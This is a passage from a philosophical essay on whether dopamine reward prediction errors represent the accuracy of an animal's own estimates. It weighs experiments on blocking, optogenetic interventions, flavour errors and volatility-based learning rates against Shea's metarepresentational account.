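The signal's two consumers, the actor and the critic, are no problem for Egan, who can use a different gloss for each. On a theory that starts from error detection, the signal plays its special role only in the critic. The actor's preference doesn't predict anything, so no reward can show that it was mistaken.

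Finally, suppose an engineer disconnects the critic's update and fixes the baseline at 3. When the agent goes left and gets 5, the error is still +2 and affects the actor as before. But nothing now corrects the baseline, so there is little reason to say that the baseline represents the average reward, or that the error represents the baseline as too low. On Shea's theory, and on Millikan's if the engineer designed the agent this way from the start, two learners could compute the same error by the same subtraction, but only one would have a metarepresentation.

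## What would count as evidence, and what have the dopamine experiments found?

A brain signal that looks like the result of a subtraction is not enough to support Shea's claim. Experimenters also have to find out which expectation is used in the subtraction and what the result changes.

### Three tests

*Does the signal follow the stored estimate when that estimate differs from the real average?* The two differ whenever an animal is still learning or has learned something false. A signal that followed the real average would not correct a wrong estimate, as the example of the rat that expected too much juice showed.

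An experimenter can test whether the estimate alone affects the signal by changing the estimate inside the brain without changing the rewards. This separates the estimate from the record of past payoffs, which it usually matches.

*Does the error signal change the earlier value estimate in proportion to the size of the error?* Shea's learner adds αδ to its estimate, where δ is the prediction error and α is the learning rate, so doubling the error should double the change. If the signal were only an instruction about behaviour, it wouldn't have to change any estimate.

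| What the signal is about | If the estimate differs from the real average | If only the estimate changes | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice compared with the real average | Follows the average | Stays the same | Doesn't correct it |
| Juice compared with past payoffs | Follows the payoffs | Stays the same | Can correct it |
| Juice compared with an amount, such as eight drops | Follows the estimate | Changes | Corrects it in proportion |
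| What to do, and nothing else | No prediction | No prediction | None required |
| The estimate compared with the juice (Shea) | Follows the estimate | Changes | Corrects it in proportion |

If the dopamine signal failed any of these tests, that would count against Shea's claim about it. Even a full set of passes can't prove the claim, because the reading on which the signal compares six drops with *eight drops* makes the same predictions. The tests can still rule out the other readings and show whether the brain contains the kind of learner Shea describes.

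### From the juice to the light

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) combined recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys with the mathematics of TD learning. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then got fruit juice. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its usual rate when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light, even though there was no stimulus at that moment.

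The juice was the same on the first and last days, and the light predicted it equally well for a monkey that touched the lever. A signal that compared the juice with the real average should therefore have shown no burst on either day. But over several days of training, the monkey also gets used to the room and learns to reach for the lever, and dopamine neurons respond briefly to things just because they are new. The monkey's record of past payoffs changes too, so these recordings can't separate the effect of the record from that of the estimate.

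Schultz and colleagues said that to use a TD error, a brain would need a measure of reward, a signal for the change in predicted reward from one moment to the next, and a place to add the two. The result would then have to reach the areas that construct the prediction, where it would control how connections change. Shea's argument relies most on this last requirement, and recordings from dopamine neurons alone can't show that the brain meets it.

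The paper describes the neurons as coding an error in the animal's predictions, and also as detecting how good events are relative to those predictions. The recordings are consistent with both descriptions, although the first sounds like Shea's claim and the second like a claim about events in the world.

### Equal rewards, unequal expectations

A better version of the first test would give an animal two situations with the same reward but different expectations, on the same day. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, did this with a procedure called blocking. They first taught monkeys that picture A came before juice and picture B did not. They then showed A together with a new picture, X, and B together with another new picture, Y. Juice followed both pairs equally often, and the monkeys didn't have to do anything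 to get it.

In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the prediction is the sum of the estimates for all the cues present. If the juice is worth 10, A has an estimate of 10 and the other pictures start at zero. The error after A and X is then 10 − (10 + 0) = 0, so the monkey should learn nothing about X. The error after B and Y is 10 − (0 + 0) = +10, so it should learn about Y.

In the first trials with these pairs, 19 of 38 neurons responded significantly to the juice after B and Y, but only 9 did after A and X. The monkeys then saw X and Y alone, without juice. In the two seconds after the picture appeared, they licked for a median of 323 milliseconds for Y and 0 for X. They looked at all the pictures, so the difference was not due to a failure to notice X.

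This is good evidence that the signal does not compare the juice with the real average, which was the same for both pairs. The tests with X and Y alone add a little more evidence. When no juice followed, 30 of 85 neurons reduced their firing after Y, but only one did after X. Surprise juice after X activated all three neurons that Waelti and colleagues tested. Yet juice had followed X and Y equally often during training, so a signal that compared the juice with how often it had followed each picture should have been the same for both.

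If the monkey's estimate depends only on past rewards, some description of those rewards will always match it. One could define the relevant record so that it credits A with the juice that came after A and X, but that rule just describes how the monkey forms its estimates. Only an intervention inside the brain can make the estimate differ from every such description.

Blocking also makes it less clear which estimate "the earlier estimate" refers to. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first error of +10 raises the estimates for B and Y to 2 each. On the next trial they sum to 4, which falls short of the juice by 6, so the error is +6. The learner doesn't store this combined prediction. It stores separate estimates for B and Y, and it changes both. If the error is about an estimate, then it is about the monkey's combined prediction for that trial, while the revision applies to the separate estimates.

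### Interfering with the expectation

In *Arithmetic and local circuitry underlying dopamine prediction errors*, Eshel, Bukwich and colleagues (2015) asked how dopamine neurons combine reward with expectation. They gave mice between 0.1 and 20 microlitres of water. On about half the trials the water came without warning, and on the rest an odour signalled when it would come but not how much there would be.

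Subtracting the expectation would reduce the neurons' response by the same amount whatever the volume of water, whereas dividing by it would reduce large responses more than small ones. Subtraction fitted better, both on average and in 35 of 40 individual neurons. This matters for Shea's claim because division would give a ratio instead of a difference.

However, the neurons' firing levels off as rewards get larger, and the subtraction applies to this flattened response. An extra microlitre therefore increases firing less when the reward is large than when it is medium. The signal can't represent a difference in microlitres on any simple scale, though it could represent a difference in how much the water is worth to the mouse.

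#### Adding and removing expectation

The ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain, contains both dopamine neurons and neurons that release the inhibitory chemical GABA. *How Prediction Errors Shape Perception, Attention, and Motivation* describes earlier recordings in which these GABA neurons stayed active between a cue and its outcome. Their activity was proportional to the reward the cue predicted and did not depend on whether the reward then came, so they seem to signal the expected reward.

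Eshel and colleagues made the GABA neurons sensitive to light and used a laser to switch them on while mice received unexpected water. The dopamine neurons responded less, and again the reduction fitted subtraction better than division. The mice had not learned to treat the laser as a sign of water, since it didn't make them lick in anticipation. In other mice, they used the laser to silence the GABA neurons around the time of an expected reward. The dopamine neurons then responded more strongly, as if the mice had expected the reward less, although silencing the GABA neurons reversed only part of the normal effect of expectation.

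These interventions changed neither the water nor the mouse's history of rewards, so a signal that compared the water with the real average or with past payoffs should have stayed the same. The result of the second test therefore supports Shea's view, but it equally supports the view that the signal compares the reward with an amount.

However, the GABA neurons may only pass on an estimate that the brain stores somewhere else. If so, the laser changed a copy and left the stored estimate alone, much like the earlier example of a learner that stores 8 but uses 7 in the subtraction. In a further experiment, six mice had learned that odours B and D both came before the same small amount of water. The experimenters then switched on the GABA neurons, now on both sides of the brain, whenever D appeared. The mice came to lick less for D than for B, even on occasional trials without the laser.

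Suppose D brings 2 units of water, the stored estimate is 2, and the laser adds 1 to the copy. The error is 2 − 3 = −1, so the estimate falls until it reaches 1. The copy is then 2 and the error is zero, so the mouse is left expecting half the water that D brings.

As with the faulty copy of 8, the error is false if it is about the stored estimate and true if it is about the amount used in the subtraction. The mouse's behaviour is consistent with either interpretation. To settle whether the brain behaves like this model, someone would have to change the stored estimate directly and check whether the signal changed accordingly.

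### Artificial bursts

Blocking can be used to test whether dopamine causes learning. If a rat fails to learn about a new cue because the expected reward produces no dopamine burst, then an artificial burst at that moment should make it learn. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*. Rats learned that they could get sugar water from a port while a sound played. The experimenters then added a light to the sound and gave the same sugar water. In one group, they used a laser to stimulate the rats' dopamine neurons for a second just as the sugar water arrived. One control group received the same stimulation between trials. Another received the laser as the sugar water arrived but lacked the gene that would have made its neurons respond.

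On the first test with the light alone, the rats that had received well-timed bursts spent more time in the port than either control group. The effect was short-lived, and the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant when averaged over all three test trials (p = 0.055).

A second experiment replaced the sugar water with plain water. Rats normally lose interest quickly, but those given artificial bursts when the water arrived kept coming to the port. The next day, without stimulation, they still reached the port faster than the controls, although they no longer spent more time there. The bursts therefore seem to have had a lasting effect.

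Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the bursts had simply made the sugar water more rewarding. They stimulated dopamine neurons while rats drank one of two flavours they liked equally, and the rats' preferences didn't change. This suggests that the bursts affected what the rats learned about the light, not how much they liked the sugar water.

The third test has two parts, and these results bear mainly on the first. They show that a burst is enough to change later behaviour, but not that the size of the change is proportional to the size of the burst. Testing for proportionality would require bursts of several sizes and a way to convert firing into a number like δ. It would also have to account for the response levelling off for large rewards.

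It is also unclear whether the burst changed an *estimate*. Time spent in the port could reflect a stronger expectation of sugar water, or just a stronger tendency to approach the port when the light is on. Only a change in the expectation would support Shea's claim.

Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, cite another group's study in which artificial dopamine bursts made animals learn about a blocked cue. When the experimenters then made the reward less attractive, the animals responded less to the cue. If the animals had only learned to approach the cue, their response would not have dropped, so the burst must have connected the cue with something about the reward. This counts against reading the burst as purely an instruction to act. A single stored number for expected reward wouldn't have fallen immediately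 either, which suggests that the animals learned more than Shea's simple learner can store.

### One error or two?

Shea's model requires dopamine to correct estimates for actions, which experiments where monkeys only wait for juice can't test. Colas, Pauli and colleagues looked for two error signals in people in *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* (2017). A state-value error is the difference between what happens and the estimate for the situation, whatever the person does in it. An action-value error is calculated the same way, but with the estimate for the chosen action.

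The state-value error and the action-value error can differ even when both value estimates are right. In the earlier left-right example, the state was worth 3 and going left was worth 5, so going left gives a state-value error of +2 and an action-value error of 0.

In most tasks these errors rise and fall together, so Colas and colleagues designed one in which they could vary separately. On half the trials, people watched as one picture led to another and then to money or nothing. On the other half, they chose left or right, and their choice affected which of the same later pictures they saw. Thirty-nine people did this in a brain scanner. Twenty individually chose better than chance, and the researchers excluded four people whose choices did not depend on the outcomes. Of the models compared, the one that best explained the choices combined an actor, a critic and value estimates for actions.

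The state-value error appeared in the substantia nigra, a midbrain area that contains many dopamine neurons, and in the striatum, which receives much of their output. Evidence for the action-value error also appeared throughout the striatum. If both signals exist, "the earlier estimate" is an estimate of a state's value for one and of an action's value for the other. Shea's model applies directly to the action-value error. The state-value error fits the actor-critic arrangement, where only its role in the critic supports Shea's conclusion. However, the scans measured blood oxygen, so they show where activity correlated with each error but not what the error changed.

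It is also hard to tell which expectation the brain compares with the reward. A person can form an expectation from a stored average or work it out from knowledge of where actions lead, which psychologists call the model-based method. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) found that the signal in the ventral striatum reflected both kinds of prediction, in about the same proportions as people's choices did. They had expected it to reflect stored averages alone.

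Suppose a learner believes that going left leads to a ten-drop tray 80% of the time and to nothing otherwise, so they expect eight drops. If the tray turns out to hold only six, the error is −2, but the learner has no stored estimate of eight to correct. They have to change their belief about the tray instead. As in Pain and Mann's hierarchy, the error could still be about the earlier prediction, but not because the learner later changes that prediction.

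### Errors about flavour

The experiments described so far all treat reward as a single quantity. Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information beyond value*, point out that many studies have confirmed how well dopamine fits this account, but far fewer have tested its assumption that dopamine plays no part in learning about features of a reward that don't affect its value. They review studies in rats and humans that did test this assumption, and conclude that the dopamine signal is much richer than this account assumes.

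Stalnaker and colleagues tested two of these features, grape and tropical punch flavours, in rats that liked both equally. They recorded from 30 neurons that they identified as probably dopaminergic. When the number of drops changed, the neurons behaved as the usual theory predicts. But they also fired more when only the flavour changed.

A single neuron's firing didn't show whether the flavour had changed to grape or to punch, but a computer program could tell from the pattern across all 30 neurons. It could do this only for the drops whose flavour had changed, and only in about the first ten trials after the change. Once the rats had got used to the new flavour, the program did no better than chance. So the pattern carried information about flavour only when the rats had mispredicted it. Scans of the human midbrain gave a similar result for sweet and savoury food smells, which a program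 identified about 63% of the time on the trial when the smell unexpectedly switched.

Dopamine also seems to be necessary for this kind of learning. In *Optogenetic blockade of dopamine transients prevents learning induced by changes in reward features*, Chang, Gardner and colleagues (2017) reported that suppressing brief dopamine signals stopped rats from learning both when the flavour of an expected reward changed and when they got extra reward.

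If the signal were only about value, a burst at a change of flavour would represent the rat's value estimate as too low when it was exactly right. That would be an odd mistake for a healthy brain to make every time. Gardner and colleagues avoid it by letting the signal cover several predictions. In a learner of this kind, each feature *j* of the world has its own estimate, Mⱼ(s), of how much of that feature will follow a state, and its own error:

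δⱼ = fⱼ + γMⱼ(s′) − Mⱼ(s)

Here fⱼ is how much of the feature the animal has just encountered. If the feature is reward, the error is the ordinary TD error. If a rat expects three drops of grape and gets three drops of punch, the errors are −3 for grape, +3 for punch and 0 for the number of drops.

Adding these errors gives zero, which doesn't explain why the neurons fired *more*. The theory needs another assumption, for example that an unexpected flavour affects firing more than a missing one does. Stalnaker and colleagues speculate that it does, but their experiment couldn't separate the two effects.

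Defenders of the older view can argue that a burst of dopamine only enables learning, while the areas receiving it determine what the animal learns. The burst would then be close to a pure instruction to update. The information in the pattern of firing makes this less likely, but only if the receiving areas use that information, and nobody has shown that they do. Artificial stimulation is hard for the newer view to explain, because it drives many neurons at once and should scramble any pattern. One suggested explanation is that the real reward still arrives at the same moment and separately affects the firing.

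If the broader theory is right, Shea's claim is too narrow, but the signal could still represent the rat's prediction as differing from what came, whether the prediction was about flavour, amount or something else. The first-order alternative would broaden in the same way. On that view the signal might mean "punch instead of grape", which describes only the drink, while on Shea's it might mean "punch instead of the predicted grape", which also mentions a prediction.

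### Neurons with different errors

Differences between dopamine neurons also complicate the evidence. In one task, mice ran down a virtual corridor past towers on the left and right, and got a reward for turning towards the side with more towers. As the mice ran, some neurons responded to the mouse's position, others to the direction it faced, and others to towers on one side. When the reward came, most responded similarly.

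The vector model of prediction error explains this by supposing that the value estimate is a sum of contributions from many features, and that each dopamine neuron deals with its own feature:

δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ[γφᵢ(s′) − φᵢ(s)]

where φᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, wᵢ is how much that feature adds to the estimate, and N is the number of features. Suppose that two features contribute 5 and 3 to an estimate of 8, and that six drops arrive and end the run. One neuron's error is 3 − 5 = −2 and the other's is 3 − 3 = 0. They add up to −2, the ordinary error.

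If this model is right, no single neuron represents the whole estimate as 2 too high. The second neuron fires at its usual rate even though the estimate is wrong. The total could have the content Shea proposes if the areas receiving dopamine add the neurons' contributions together. That is plausible because each dopamine neuron spreads its output over a wide area, but the claim would then be about a population of neurons and how their targets respond.

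In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney and colleagues proposed that the variety arises instead because some neurons respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones and others do the reverse, so the estimates they train settle at different levels. With the lever that gives ten drops half the time and none otherwise, a learner with a learning rate of 0.3 for positive errors and 0.1 for negative ones settles at an estimate of 7.5, where the average rise (0.3 × 2.5) equals the average fall (0.1 × 7.5). With the rates swapped, the estimate settles at 2.5. They found that dopamine neurons in mice did differ in the reward size at which their response changed from a drop in firing to a rise.

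If this lever unexpectedly gives five drops, the optimistic estimate produces an error of −2.5 and the pessimistic one an error of +2.5. These are consistent if each error is about its own estimate, but if both were about how the juice compares with a single expected amount, at least one would be wrong.

This seems to favour a content tied to particular estimates, although a defender of the amount reading can say that the amount varies from neuron to neuron. It also counts against saying that errors represent an estimate as differing from the average reward. The optimistic learner's estimate has settled at 7.5, and learning doesn't move it towards the average, which is 2.5 lower. Several estimates together can describe how rewards vary, which an average can't do. Shea would need to change his premise that an estimate represents the average reward, but his claim about mismatch would still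 hold for each pair of error and estimate.

### Errors without reward

Dopamine in another part of the striatum may track actions rather than reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right according to a sound. They argue that dopamine at the tail of the striatum signals how far the mouse's action differs from what it usually does in that situation, and that this signal strengthens habits.

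For instance, if a learner's stored tendency to go left after a certain sound is 0.7 and the learner goes left, the error is 1 − 0.7 = +0.3, whether or not a reward follows, and the learner raises the stored number. A mouse that learned only from this error would repeat its mistakes as readily as its successes, so it also needs the usual reward prediction error to learn which choice is correct.

These results don't conflict with Shea's claim about value estimates, which concerns a different signal, but they do mean that a signal isn't a reward prediction error just because dopamine carries it. The new signal raises the same question about what the error represents. The error could be about the stored 0.7 if that number is a prediction of what the mouse will do. But if it is only the strength of a habit, "do this more often" seems to describe everything the error does, as it did for the actor's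 preferences.

### Looking back from the reward

A more serious challenge is the proposal that dopamine doesn't carry a reward prediction error at all. Jeong and colleagues, in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), argued that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and gets 50 rewards, 40 of them just after a tone. A tone is then followed by a reward 40% of the time, while a reward is preceded by a tone 80% of the time. The mouse can store the 80% figure, compare it with how common tones are in general, and calculate the 40% figure when it needs a forecast (0.8 × 50/100 = 0.4).

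On this account, dopamine signals that an event is worth tracing to a cause. This signal often looks like a prediction error, but the two theories sometimes make different predictions. Jeong and colleagues gave untrained mice sugar water at random times and found that the dopamine response to it grew with experience. If dopamine signalled prediction error, the response should have stayed large, or shrunk as the mice came to expect some sugar water in that place. But the response may have grown partly because new animals have to learn to recognise the reward quickly.

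If Jeong and colleagues were right in general, dopamine would not be evidence for Shea's claim. The brain would not be comparing the reward with an earlier value estimate, so the signal could not represent a mismatch between them. His argument would still apply to any learner that did make the comparison, including a computer program, but he could no longer use dopamine to show that rats make it.

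In a 2025 reply, Qian and colleagues trained mice to associate an odour with a reward, then gave them extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the odour and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a second odour signalled the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response to the original odour changed. The researchers argued that TD learning can explain this difference if the learner represents the time between trials in a suitable way, but that the backward-looking model can't.

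In TD terms, the response to the odour is the discounted estimate for the odour minus the estimate for waiting. Unannounced rewards make waiting more valuable, so the odour brings a smaller improvement. The reward that follows the odour is the same as before, but the estimate for waiting, the state the mouse has just left, is higher. On Shea's account, the error is about that estimate.

The reply depends on the phrase "in a suitable way". A TD model can fit many results if its designer is free to choose which states it distinguishes, and the states a mouse distinguishes are hard to observe. Using these results to support Shea's claim therefore requires independent evidence that the mouse has an estimate for waiting. An experimenter could look for it by, for example, changing that estimate directly and measuring the response to the odour again.

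## Do learning systems use prediction errors to judge how reliable their estimates are?

A learner that only corrects its estimates has no further use for an error after the correction. Some learners also keep a record of their errors and use it to decide how much to weigh an old estimate against new evidence, or which of two estimates should control behaviour. If brains do this, they treat errors as information about how far to trust an estimate. That would be better evidence that the errors represent accuracy than a single correction is.

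On the first-order reading that was hardest to rule out, an error of −2 represents six drops as two fewer than *eight drops*. This works for one error at a time. Suppose a rat expects 8, 7 and 7.5 drops over three presses and gets 6, 8 and 6. The errors are −2, +1 and −1.5, with an average size of 1.5. On this reading, the average combines distances from three different amounts, which have nothing in common except that the rat expected them. It is therefore hard to explain what the average is for without mentioning the rat's estimates.

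Defenders of a first-order reading can reply that the average represents the lever as unpredictable. Experiments can test this, because a learner can have an accurate estimate of a very unpredictable lever or a bad estimate of a perfectly regular one.

### Learning faster after a surprise

In 1980, the psychologists John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed that animals learn faster about cues that have recently come with surprises. In a common modern version, the learner stores a second number for each cue, its associability, A:

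V ← V + κAδ

A ← (1 − η)A + η|δ|

Here |δ| is the size of the error, ignoring its sign, κ is a constant, and η sets how quickly A follows recent errors. The learner uses the old A for each correction, so a surprise affects how much it learns next time.

*A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* (Piray and Daw, 2021) describes one of Hall and Pearce's experiments. Rats learned that a tone came before a moderate shock. Some of them then heard the tone a few times without any shock, before the experimenters made the shock stronger for all the rats. The rats that had experienced the omissions learned about the stronger shock much faster than the others, although the omissions had given them no reason to expect one.

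Researchers often describe associability as being about predictions. *Dissociable Learning Processes Underlie Human Pain Conditioning* says that it "keeps track of the uncertainty of predictions", for example. The formula only partly supports this description. If the payoff follows at once and the estimate stays fixed, then

average δ² = noise variance + (value error)²

where the noise variance measures how much single payoffs vary around the lever's average.

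| Lever | Estimate | Size of each error | Noise variance | (Value error)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives 10 drops | 5 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Gives 10 or 0 with equal chance | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |

If both estimates were held at 5, the levers would have the same associability, even though the estimate is badly wrong for the regular lever and exactly right for the random one. An experimenter could therefore use levers like these to test whether a brain signal tracks inaccuracy or variability. A signal that tracks inaccuracy should be high only for the regular lever, and one that tracks variability should be high only for the random lever.

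Animals don't always learn as the Pearce–Hall rule predicts. If a light was followed by a reward on only half of trials, animals take longer to stop responding once the rewards end than if it was followed by a reward on every trial. The rule predicts that they would stop sooner, because rewarding only half of trials produces more large errors, which should speed up learning.

*Differential roles of human striatum and amygdala in associative learning* (Li, Schiller and colleagues, 2011) looked for signed errors and associability in the human brain. In its reversal task, a cue that had predicted a mild shock stopped predicting it, and another cue began to. Amygdala activity followed associability, and striatum activity followed the signed error. A reversal changes what the cues predict as well as making an old estimate wrong, so this result doesn't settle what associability represents.

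*Evidence for Model-based Computations in the Human Amygdala during Pavlovian Conditioning* (2013) compares amygdala activity with two models that predicted nearly the same outcomes but differed in the precision, or certainty, of their predictions. Only one model included information about when to expect reversals. Its precision fitted the activity best and had almost no correlation with Pearce–Hall associability. A reliability signal should behave like this, changing even when the estimate stays the same. The amygdala also seems to contribute to learning rates, since damage to its central nucleus in rats weakens the effect of surprise on later learning.

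### A variance for each estimate

The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, gives each estimate a variance, w. This is the squared distance that the learner should expect, on average, between its estimate and the true value. The filter also uses the noise variance, s, and the volatility, v, which is the variance of the changes in the lever's average from one press to the next. After each payoff, the learner computes

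α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

V ← V + αδ

w ← (1 − α)(w + v)

Suppose the noise variance is 4 and the lever's average never changes, so v = 0. If the estimate's variance is 4, the learning rate is 4/8 = 0.5, and an error of 10 moves the estimate by 5. If the variance is 1, the learning rate is 1/5 = 0.2, and the same error moves the estimate by only 2. The estimate's variance falls from 4 to 1 after three presses.

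This learner gives more weight to an estimate based on more experience, but the size of its errors doesn't affect how much. After three presses, the variance is 1 whether the errors were all 0 or all 10. Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, calls this feature of such models "unsatisfying" and "counterintuitive", since past rewards do seem to affect how fast animals learn.

It is also unclear whether the variance is about the estimate or only about the lever. With an estimate of 8 and a variance of 1, the learner gives a probability of about 95% to the lever's average being between 6 and 10 drops. This could be put as "the lever probably gives between 6 and 10 drops on average" or as "the estimate of 8 is probably within 2 drops of the truth". Both justify the same small correction, but only the second mentions an estimate. So the learner can be uncertain about the lever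 without representing its own uncertainty.

#### When errors count against an estimate

Errors matter more if the learner has to work out how volatile the world is. Gershman adds a rule that compares each squared error with its expected value, w + v + s. If the estimate's variance (w) is 1, volatility (v) is 0 and the noise variance (s) is 4, the expected value is 5. An error of 10 gives a squared error of 100, so the learner raises v. If it raises v to 3, the learning rate with w at 1 goes up from 0.2 to 0.5. The learner has treated the error as a sign that its old estimate may be out of date. But it directly changed its figure for how fast the lever changes, and its lower trust in the estimate follows from that.

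A large error may also be due to noise, which should make the learner slower to change its estimate. Raising the noise variance from 4 to 9 in the same example lowers the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.1. Piray and Daw point out that the order of the payoffs helps to distinguish noise from volatility. Noise makes successive payoffs less alike, whereas volatility makes them more alike, because a lever that starts paying more tends to keep doing so for a while.

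Their model estimates both how much the world is changing and how noisy rewards are. This can explain why omitting a few rewards after steady training speeds up learning, while consistently rewarding only half of trials slows it down. The omissions suggest that the world has changed, while rewards on half of trials suggest noise.

*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (2025) also separates randomness in outcomes, incomplete knowledge of how likely they are, and change in the environment. All three can produce large errors:

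| Situation | Recent errors | Noise | Volatility | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random payoffs, steady average, many presses | Large | High | Low | Low |
| Constant payoff, first press, poor estimate | Large | Low | Low | High |
| Average payoff keeps changing | Large | Low | High | High |

An experimenter could separate the variance of an estimate from the variability of the world by letting an animal press one lever three times and another thirty times. Rewards from the two levers would be equally noisy and have steady averages. A signal for noise or volatility should be the same for both levers, but a signal for the variance of the estimate should be higher for the lever pressed three times.

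A learner that didn't allow for noise would take every unlucky payoff as a sign of change and keep abandoning good estimates. Piray and Daw suggest that something like this happens in anxiety. They cite a study of 122 people in which the anxious group was more likely to switch to another option after a loss, as their model predicts. Another study found no significant overall effect of anxiety on learning rates, but Piray and Daw argue that the study may have been too small to detect one.

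### Volatility in the human brain

*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people learn faster when the world is more volatile. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between blue and green, one of which was correct on each trial. In the stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In the volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, but which colour that was switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the people did the volatile phase first.

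People had higher learning rates in the volatile phase. A Bayesian learner that calculated its learning rate from the outcomes predicted 87% of their choices. Models with one or two fitted learning rates per person predicted 85% and 86%. The margin is small, but the Bayesian learner's learning rate was not fitted to each person, so it had less freedom to fit the data.

Behrens and colleagues then had 18 people do a shorter version in a brain scanner. When people saw the outcome of a choice, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, rose with the Bayesian learner's estimate of volatility. No other region passed their statistical threshold. People with a stronger effect had higher learning rates on average. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for ten other explanations, including the size of the prediction error.

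However, volatility makes the estimate less certain, so volatility and uncertainty usually rise together. When Behrens and colleagues included both in the same analysis, each explained a slightly different part of the activity. Activity in the region may therefore reflect both how fast the world is changing and how uncertain the estimate is. The task also couldn't vary noise independently, because when an outcome can only be right or wrong, its probability determines how much it varies.

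A better design varies noise and volatility separately. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (2026), participants move a bucket to catch coins dropped by an invisible bird, in four blocks that combine high or low volatility with high or low noise. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* (2025) cites evidence from this line of research that people tell the two apart, though some do it better than others. People are therefore less likely to be judging an estimate only by the size of recent errors. But a person could succeed by representing noise and volatility, which are features of the world, without representing the estimate's accuracy.

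### Which of two systems to trust

The case that a brain represents how accurate its predictions are is stronger when it must choose between two ways of making a prediction, from stored averages or by model-based planning. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and striatal systems for behavioural control* proposes that the two systems compete, "with the one judged most accurate dominating".

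Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, tested a version of this idea called arbitration. People made two choices in a row to reach tokens worth money. The researchers varied how predictable each choice's consequences were, and whether people could collect any token or needed one particular kind.

In their model, the stored-value system becomes less reliable as the average size of its recent reward prediction errors rises. This resembles the Pearce–Hall rule, except that reliability affects which system controls behaviour, not how fast either one learns. The planning system's reliability depends on state prediction errors, which measure how unexpected the next situation was. If the planner gave a situation a probability of 0.9 and it occurred, the error is 0.1. Control moves gradually towards the more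 reliable system.

Activity in two parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the side and very front, varied with each system's reliability and with the comparison between the two. When the planning system had more control, the connections between these parts and the areas that handle stored values changed, which suggests that the brain gives the planning system control by suppressing the stored-value system.

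Both systems face the same world at the same time, so a single measure of how variable the world is couldn't explain why one gets more control. A separate measure for each system seems to be about that system's predictions. But a first-order reading can still be defended, because the model uses different kinds of errors for the two systems. One measure could represent how unpredictable rewards are, and the other how unpredictable the consequences of actions are.

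The stored-value measure has the same problem as associability. Suppose we define reliability as 1 minus the ratio of the average error size to the largest possible error, which is 10. For the lever that gives ten drops or none with equal chance, an exactly correct estimate of 5 has a reliability of only 0.5.

An experiment could separate accuracy from variability by changing only one system's estimate. Suppose a lever always gives eight drops, and an experimenter lowers the rat's stored estimate to four without changing what else it knows about the lever. The stored-value system will now make errors even though the payoff is the same. In a second condition, the experimenter makes the payoff random but waits until the stored estimate matches the new average. If the brain tracks the accuracy of the stored estimate, control should shift to the planner in the first condition, but the randomness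 in the second should not cause a shift. If the shift is similar in both, the brain is probably using the size of the errors without identifying their cause.

Factors other than reliability also affect how much people rely on planning. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) found in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* that people relied more on planning as a task became more complex, but less when it was both complex and highly uncertain. Planning takes effort, so a shift away from it doesn't prove that the brain has judged its predictions inaccurate.

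### Surprises that should not change a belief

A surprising event isn't always a reason to change a belief, because it may be due to chance. Nour, Dahoun and colleagues, in *Dopaminergic basis for signalling belief updates, but not surprise* (2018), designed a task to separate surprise from belief change. On each trial, 39 people saw a shape and heard a tone, each of which predicted whether they would win or lose money. Only one of these cues was relevant at any time, and its prediction was right about 90% of the time. Every so often the relevant cue switched, and people rated how sure they were about which one was relevant.

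Suppose someone is 90% sure that shapes are relevant. If the shape predicts a win, the tone predicts a loss, and a loss comes, their confidence in shapes should fall to 50%. If the shape and tone both predict a win and a loss comes, their confidence should stay at 90% because the loss is equally strong evidence against both, even though it was less likely than in the first case (a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.18).

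Activity in the dopamine-rich midbrain and the ventral striatum followed the size of the belief change but not improbability. Among the participants whose dopamine function was also measured, those with more dopamine receptors available in the midbrain had a weaker belief-change signal there, and those who released more dopamine after taking an amphetamine had a weaker signal in the ventral striatum. Both results are correlations between individuals, and the amphetamine result comes from only 17 people, but they make it more likely that dopamine is involved in the signal.

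This shows that the brain can distinguish a surprise that counts against a belief from one that doesn't. But the size of a belief change doesn't measure how inaccurate the belief was. If shapes really are relevant, an unlucky loss still lowers a correct belief from 90% to 50%. The signal could represent the outcome as informative about which cue matters, which is a fact about the task, not the person's belief. An experimenter could test this by showing the same outcome to people whose prior beliefs differ but should change by the same amount. The signal should differ between these people if it represents how far their earlier beliefs were from the truth, but not if it represents the amount of change.

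Nour and colleagues found no clear signed reward prediction error in these regions. They suggest this was because participants were trying to identify the relevant sense, not win money. Their result therefore doesn't show that one signal serves both functions.

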